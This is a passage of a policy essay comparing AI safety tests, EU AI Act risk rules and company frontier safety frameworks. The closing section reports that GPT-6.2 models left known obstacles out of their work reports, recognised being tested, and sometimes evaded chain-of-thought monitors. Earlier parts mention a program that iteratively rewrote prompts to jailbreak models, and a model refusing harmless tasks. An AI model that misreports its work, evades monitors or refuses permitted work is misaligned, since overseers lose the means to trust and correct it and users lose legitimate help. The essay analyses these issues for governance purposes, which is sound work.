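MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest models among those that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and fairly openly available, and using the worse of their scores. The table shows what each grade would require if the reference gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts, and if it improved to 0.5%. Both percentages are invented.

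| Grade | Rule | Harmful replies if the reference is 2% | Harmful replies if the reference is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 1% | At most 0.25% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 6% or more | 1.5% or more |

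A chatbot that gave harmful replies to 1% of prompts would fall from Very Good to Fair without having changed. This is useful if the aim is to raise expectations as technology improves. A developer can hardly call a safety level unattainable when two small, freely available models have reached it. China's 90% pass mark does not rise in this way, so it will become easier to reach as models improve.

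But a relative mark doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the best small models were all dangerous, a dangerous chatbot could still be rated Good. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed minimum, and could raise it periodically as the reference improves so that it doesn't become too easy.

The jury's mistakes affect the two kinds of mark differently. If the jury wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to give harmful replies 1% of the time, ten times the limit for Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system had earned that grade on either the safety benchmark or the newer test. The jury's false alarms could be part of the reason.

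Ghosh and colleagues note that the jury's mistakes affect relative grades less, because the jury makes the same mistakes about the reference. But the errors do not cancel completely. If a chatbot's true rate of harmful replies is 0.6% and the reference's is 2%, the ratio is 0.3 and the chatbot should be graded Very Good. False alarms raise the apparent rates to about 1.6% and 3%, so the ratio becomes 0.53 and the chatbot is graded only Good. False alarms push every system's ratio towards one, which hides some of the difference between a careful developer and an average one.

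### Asking the same question more than once

Both tests can rely on a single reply to each question. That gives a fair estimate of average performance, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would give an equally good reply next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture.

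Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in groups of four, with each group containing slight variations on the same task, and tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct replies. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

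They based the estimate on six replies to each prompt. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four chosen at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(6, 4), the number of ways to choose four replies from six, is 15. A model that gets five of six replies right scores 83% on a single try, but the chance that four replies chosen from those six are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Small differences between models therefore become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 replies had to be correct.

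GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its mistakes were independent, it would have a 70% chance of getting all 16 replies to a prompt right. It actually did so for 92.4% of prompts, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few of them. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

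Two chatbots that both score 90% on a set of dangerous questions can pose different risks. One might always fail the same tenth of the questions, and its developer can find and fix those failures. If the other fails every question one time in ten, a user who asks it the same thing ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful reply. A determined or desperate person may well keep asking, so the second chatbot could be much more dangerous to that user.

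Kelly and colleagues' percentages do not predict how often a chatbot will give harmful advice. The researchers were not testing safety, they kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images. But their method would also work for harmful advice. A developer could write four versions of each of 1,000 dangerous questions and ask each version four times. This would produce 16,000 replies, only a third more than an official AILuminate test.

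The study also found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although all of the tasks were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which is better than ignoring them.

### The case for a common minimum

A common test answers both main claims about fairness. A pass mark of 90% does not demand perfection, and a published list of risks tells developers which harms to test for. Developers also cannot decide after seeing a disappointing score that it is good enough, as Meta could have done with BlenderBot 3. A test of a few thousand prompts costs little compared with building a chatbot, so even a small company has no good excuse for skipping it.

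A common minimum would have the most effect on developers that otherwise would not test at all. It would have less effect on faults it does not list. Neither AILuminate nor GB/T 45654 has a category for sycophancy, so OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update could have passed both. A company might also treat the minimum as sufficient and cite its pass when somebody is hurt. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, but a company could advertise a grade of Very Good without repeating that warning.

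Developers also helped to write both tests. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the drafters of the Chinese standard, and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia contributed to AILuminate. Developers know the technology well, but they have an interest in a pass mark that their own products can reach.

### Teaching to the test

The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If a provider trains its model on the questions in the final test, the model may learn those answers without becoming safer in general. Monthly updates to the bank help, but a provider that writes its own new questions can keep them similar to the old ones.

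AILuminate's hidden prompts are a better defence. MLCommons also keeps some prompts in reserve to rotate into the test and see whether a model does worse on unfamiliar ones. But the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, and a developer can still train a model to handle that style of question.

Teaching to the test can make a model safer, because a model that learns to refuse 12,000 varied requests for help with self-harm and violence will probably refuse many others. It does harm when the test is narrow and the developer neglects whatever the test omits, such as long conversations.

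A fixed set of prompts also cannot represent an attacker who learns from each refusal. Ghosh and colleagues report an experiment by the company PRISM Eval, in which a program kept rewriting its prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since drafted a separate test of such attacks, often called jailbreaks, and most systems tested received a lower grade than they had for ordinary safety. MLCommons describes the draft's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", so the test is not yet a sound basis for blocking a release.

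### Weak enforcement

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of its standard, because the country's AI companies compete fiercely and their models change quickly. A provider can run the test in-house on questions it wrote itself, and officials who review the paperwork may not discover that the questions were easy. Provincial regulators conduct a written review of assessments for human-like chatbots once a year, but they can also order a new assessment and inspect a provider that failed to do one.

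The fines for violating the rules on human-like chatbots are trivial for a large company. The maximum, according to Latham & Watkins, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. Regulators' power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, and so is the requirement that app stores refuse to list any app that lacks an assessment.

AILuminate has no legal force, so its influence depends on customers. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by companies including Google and Microsoft. It would let developers take practice and official tests before release, and would turn the results into a simple risk label for buyers. This voluntary label is likely to work better for business customers than for the people most at risk, because a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers might insist on a good label, while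 a teenager downloading a free app probably won't look for one.

Singer and Sheehan contrast China's central oversight with California's reliance on lawsuits, and note that neither approach has been tested at scale. The two could support each other, because a regulator can require a test before anyone is hurt and a lawsuit can reveal that a company passed it by choosing easy questions.

### Averages and the single severe failure

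An overall score can hide a serious weakness in one category. For example, a chatbot might give harmful replies to 6% of AILuminate's prompts about suicide and to 0.5% of the prompts in each of the other 11 categories. Its overall rate would be just under 1%. If the reference system had a rate of 2% in every category, the chatbot would be graded Very Good overall but Poor on suicide. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could notice the problem, whereas a single pass rate under the Chinese standard would hide it.

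Requiring a pass in every category would solve this, but it needs more questions. If a chatbot gives acceptable replies to 18 of 20 questions about health, its true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard are enough to judge whether a chatbot passes 90% of the time, but too few to prove that it meets the limit of 0.1%. By the rule of three, even a perfect result leaves an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

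Failures differ in severity even within a category. A reply that omits a helpline and one that discourages a child from telling a parent about suicidal thoughts each count as one failure, if they count at all. A regulator could name a few kinds of reply that are bad enough to stop a release regardless of the average. People would have to confirm each case, since an automated jury flags some replies wrongly, but the work would be manageable. If the jury wrongly flagged 1% of 12,000 replies, reviewers would have about 120 more to read.

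Such a rule would need to fix the number of questions in advance. A longer test is more likely to reveal a rare failure, so if developers chose the number, those who tested most thoroughly would be the most likely to fail.

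## The EU AI Act: residual risk that must be judged acceptable

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) to reduce a high-risk system's residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes this judgment, whereas China's standard sets a number to reach. On the usual reading, Article 9 covers few chatbots, and it will not apply to any before December 2027.

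### Article 9, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended in July 2026. It requires the provider to first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, it must add any risks that appear in monitoring data and repeat the process throughout the system's life.

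Because foreseeable misuse counts, a provider could not dismiss a risk by forbidding the misuse in its terms of service, as OpenAI tried to do in *Raine*. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so many companies would have to start.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This limit is a concession to the argument that demanding perfection is unfair. Read literally, it also excludes a severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce, which may be the best reason not to release a system. A court could avoid that result by treating a narrower product or a smaller group of users as a design choice.

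The provider must first reduce risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls, and then give information and sometimes training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends much the same order.

The residual risk of each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. The second requirement matters because small risks add up. Suppose a system has 20 independent hazards, each of which causes harm in one of every 10,000 uses. The chance of at least one harm in a given use is:

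1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.2%, or one in 500

A provider might reasonably accept each of the 20 risks but not the total.

Finally, the provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For a recruitment tool, the metric could be the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects, and the threshold could be 95% confidence that this share is at most 5%. Although the threshold must be set in advance, the provider can still choose an easy one. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

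### Who decides what is acceptable

The Act does not define "acceptable". The provider makes the judgment and documents it, and a national authority may later disagree.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the proposal's approach to acceptability unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness, costs and benefits. Lawmakers dropped "as far as possible", the strictest rule, but did not adopt the European Parliament's explicit reasonableness test for residual risk or any other clear replacement. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may now weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit.

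The answer could change what a provider has to build. Suppose a safeguard would cost €1.5 million and prevent €1 million of harm. A provider using a plain cost-benefit test would leave it out. Under ALARP, the British rule described in the first section, the provider would probably have to add it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Under "as far as possible", the provider might have to add it even if it cost €50 million.

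Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU formally recognises, may narrow this uncertainty. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was available.

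The most important standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft, which went out for comment in May. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the German standards body, providers would have to establish objective criteria for acceptability, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The standard should make a provider's reasoning easier to check, but it probably will not set a common European threshold for acceptable risk.

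### Which chatbots are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It may also be high-risk because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who can get a loan.

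The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

The list does not include homework help or companionship, so a general chatbot is not usually high-risk. On this reading, Article 9 would not cover conversations like those in *Raine*, even though a chatbot that discourages a child from seeking help can do far more damage than one that misreads a CV.

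The main duty for an ordinary chatbot is transparency. The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. This is useful, but a dangerous chatbot can still comply. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, so the worst conduct may be illegal, but the ban does not specify which tests a developer should run before launch.

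The European Commission may soon widen the high-risk category. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable and did not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and noted that many providers openly promote theirs for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

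If a general assistant became high-risk in this way, its provider would arguably have to judge the risks of all its intended uses, including conversations with people in distress. Article 9 would then come much closer to covering the harms in the ChatGPT lawsuits. But a provider could avoid this by consistently excluding the listed uses from its contracts, manuals and advertising, without changing how the assistant replies to suicidal users. The guidelines would also not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

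### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The Act regulates the underlying model separately from the chatbot built on it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks arising from advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the relevant rules said they had expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

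Those rules are the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way. A signatory must write down its acceptance criteria and explain why they keep each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. The criteria are normally risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so that the developer considers the next level of danger before the model reaches it.

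The developer must also leave a safety margin because its tests may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 40%. If the developer thinks its testers may have missed 8 percentage points and better tools could add another 5, it should plan for 53% and treat the model as having reached the tier. These figures are invented, and the Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

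A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. Before release, the signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how it made the decision.

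Few of the launches in earlier sections came with anything like this. But the developer still chooses the criteria and may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". Much depends on whether the AI Office can challenge a weak justification. The drafters recommended expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. This makes it harder for a warning to be overlooked, as the testers' unease about GPT-4o arguably was.

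It is doubtful, though, whether the Code covers that kind of fault. The drafters thought the duties should apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models can also flatter a delusional user or give a teenager dangerous advice, so on the drafters' reading a developer could follow the Code without testing for either.

### One model, two products

Suppose a developer offers its model as a general assistant, and a recruitment software company licenses the same model for a tool that ranks job applicants.

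| | General assistant | Tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Not on the usual reading | Yes |
| Provider | The model's developer | The recruitment software company |
| Residual risk to judge | None for the assistant, but systemic risks if the model is among the most capable | Each hazard and the whole tool |
| Test thresholds for the product | None | Set in advance by the provider |
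| Main duties for the product apply from | 2 August 2026 (transparency) | 2 December 2027 |

One hazard is that the ranking tool might wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men. The company could remove names and photographs from CVs before the model processes them, have recruiters check borderline rejections, and tell employers which languages and professions it has not tested the tool on.

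It would also need a threshold. Suppose it decides that the rate of wrongful rejection for women may be at most 2 percentage points higher than for men, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit. If the tool wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants and the company tests n CVs from each sex, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n)

With 1,730 CVs from each sex, the interval extends about 2 points on either side of the measured difference, so the tool could pass only if it did no worse for women than for men in the test. With 7,000 from each, the interval extends about 1 point, and the tool could pass with a measured gap of just under 1 point. The company could also have chosen a limit of 5 points, which would have required far fewer CVs. Article 9 does not specify which limit is acceptable, though the laws against discrimination would affect the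 choice.

In a third case, an employer pastes CVs into the general assistant and asks for a ranking. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the employer may take on a provider's duties by changing the assistant's purpose. Few small employers are likely to know this, and hardly any could test the model properly.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

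| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 9 and the other high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

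The postponement is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products. The high-risk duties generally apply to older systems only once their design changes significantly. Stable software could therefore stay exempt for years, but a chatbot whose provider keeps replacing the model probably would not.

### Compensation for defective software

People hurt by a defective AI system can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, rather than under the AI Act. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and an AI developer as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

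A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test in US law. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later, so OpenAI's release of an improved model would not by itself make an older one defective.

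Manufacturers are also liable for defects they introduce through updates or leave in place by failing to supply a necessary safety update. This rule suits chatbots because a developer can make one more dangerous overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service.

The directive also makes claims over complex products easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a provider that ignored Article 9 could find it harder to defend itself. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

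Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would not help a developer that failed to look for a known fault such as sycophancy.

The law is less clear on whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper with a harmful error in its health column was not defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot's developer could cite that case, but a claimant could reply that the fault was in the software that generated the advice. That argument is stronger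 if the safeguards broke down over a long conversation than if the chatbot got one fact wrong.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data, but not discrimination. It therefore covers almost the opposite cases from Article 9. The family of a teenager harmed by a general assistant might be able to claim compensation, though Article 9 did not require the developer to test the assistant. An applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly rejected would have to seek compensation under other laws, even though the provider had to judge that risk beforehand.

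### Too vague, or too burdensome?

The complaint about vagueness is that two honest providers could build the same tool, measure the same risk and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Neither could be sure that a regulator would share its view, and a regulator would struggle to prove that either had broken the law.

The usual reply is that no single number could suit both a CV sorter and a surgical robot. Under the Chinese standard's single threshold, a chatbot can pass at 90% while failing every question about health. Article 9 is better in this respect because it requires providers to consider each hazard separately. Medical device makers have also set their own acceptability criteria for years, but independent bodies review the riskier devices before sale. The AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so a poor criterion may go unnoticed until somebody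 complains.

The vagueness would matter less if outsiders could see the criteria, but Article 9 does not require them to be published. The Commission could also give examples of acceptable and unacceptable thresholds for common uses such as recruitment. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the Act needs further guidance to keep its safeguards proportionate and effective.

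Others object to the burden of compliance, which the Omnibus was partly meant to reduce, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A strict reading of "acceptable" could delay useful products, such as new medical tools, and small companies can least afford lawyers to interpret the word. The Act limits the burden by applying Article 9 only to high-risk systems, exempting some minor tools, and letting companies combine the article's steps with risk management they already do under other EU laws.

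The cost of testing is also often modest. If a reviewer needs five minutes to decide whether an applicant is qualified, the smaller test of the ranking tool, which uses 3,460 CVs in all, would take about 290 hours, or seven weeks of one person's work. The larger test would take about 29 weeks. A company that sells to hundreds of employers can easily afford either test, but a three-person start-up might manage only the smaller one. Neither test can establish that a 2-point limit is strict enough.

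The missing standards were a fair reason for some delay, since providers could not follow guidance that did not exist. But the delay leaves the people the Act is meant to protect less protected. Until December 2027, an employer can use a ranking tool to reject applicants even if the tool's provider has never had to judge its residual risk under Article 9.

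## Company safety frameworks: thresholds for releasing a model

The AI Act leaves providers of high-risk systems to judge their own residual risk. Developers of the most capable models already make a similar judgment under policies they wrote themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, many of them after a 2024 summit in Seoul where AI companies promised to set limits on severe risks. The frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

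### What each company tracks and who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
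| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Standard for the remaining risk | "justified by corresponding benefits" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Reduced to "manageable levels" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then promises to screen conversations with classifiers, vet users who need exemptions, and keep trying to break its own safeguards. A higher threshold concerns new weapons that would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists to develop. The third covers AI systems with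 enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. A model crosses the fourth, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

None of these thresholds has a pass mark like China's 90%. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that its model will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't put a number on "significantly", and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

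The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July definition, a model can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slow AI progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic explained this publicly, and its reasoning is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement. But Anthropic changed the threshold while its models were approaching it, so it can hardly claim to have fixed the criterion in advance.

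OpenAI uses two levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that one of the two ways a model can be Critical in cybersecurity is that it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's thresholds, staff must have reviewed a safety case before launch, which is a structured argument that the risk is under control.

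At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. So in most cases, the people who judge the risk also run the business that gains from the release.

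### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. One executive said such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

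Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused and the others did not, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite also changed the kind of risk acceptance criterion. The old wording was closer to an absolute limit, although it had no number. Under the new wording, the test is whether the benefits justify the risks. HSE's objection that a large enough benefit could justify any risk applies especially strongly here, because Anthropic expects AI to accelerate science and revolutionise healthcare.

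Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In the company's defence, a promise that it would abandon under pressure gives people false assurance, and withdrawing it openly is better than quietly breaking it later. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but every company has that freedom, so that statement gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

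Anthropic still makes two conditional commitments for models that cross the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one competitor that lacks strong safeguards, which is when the temptation to weaken safety measures would be greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

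### When is a small addition to risk acceptable?

A marginal-risk argument compares what would happen if a company released its model with what would happen if it didn't, given what other developers already offer. Whether the argument is sound depends on how the harm would happen.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers offer models that could help terrorists, and that the five models together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year. If terrorists who lost access to one model would switch to another, withdrawing any single model would leave the chance at almost 10%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added almost nothing to the risk, although the five models together created all of it.

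Now suppose that the danger comes from the models' own behaviour, and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

All five models: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Four models: 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Each model adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one. The marginal-risk argument is therefore much weaker for a model that might sabotage its developer than for one that gives out information available elsewhere. It is also weak for most everyday chatbot harms. A terrorist will try other models until one helps, but a lonely teenager who gets dangerous encouragement from one chatbot probably wouldn't have looked for it in another.

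The argument also assumes that a release won't change what competitors do. But it may push them to hurry, and they can then cite it to justify their own releases. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of the argument. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the company must also compare itself with its competitors, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get explicit approval from the board and the trust. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have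 changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful checks on a hasty decision, but each company still makes the final decision itself.

### Harms too small for the frameworks

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

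In an earlier section's hypothetical case, a chatbot that raised its users' suicide rate by 1% would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, or more than 2,000 in three years. No threshold in OpenAI's framework would stop its release, because suicide is not one of the risks OpenAI tracks under it. The framework covered persuasion until April 2025, when OpenAI removed that category ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The category was about changing people's beliefs, so it might well have missed flattery anyway. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework that September, but only manipulation on a scale that could cause severe harm.

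OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests for everyday harms, covering health advice, long conversations about mental health, false answers and replies to users under 18. These tests appear in roughly the first 20 pages, while the assessment under the Preparedness Framework begins on page 71. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones, and respected age limits more consistently. This is good progress, but it is measured only against the earlier model. The Preparedness Framework sets no minimum mental health score for release.

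A company could follow its framework perfectly and still release a chatbot that flatters people in the middle of a psychotic episode. Before releasing a public chatbot, it therefore needs to decide both whether the model could help cause a catastrophe and whether it treats ordinary and vulnerable users safely enough. OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a launch concerns the second decision.

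### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had already released one model rated Critical for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Before that launch, it said it would at first offer the most advanced hacking capabilities only to a group of testers, and later extend access for defensive work. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a more economical model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day.

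OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to quotations in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI disclosed several faults in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. The models had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Two of the faults affected the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of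 thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting these problems plainly, but thought the company had no evident plan for the problem with monitoring. Mowshowitz also argued that a stronger model faces harder challenges, so alignment scores that only match its predecessor's are a sign that alignment is falling behind. That seems right for risk, because a more capable model with the same tendency to misbehave can do more damage.

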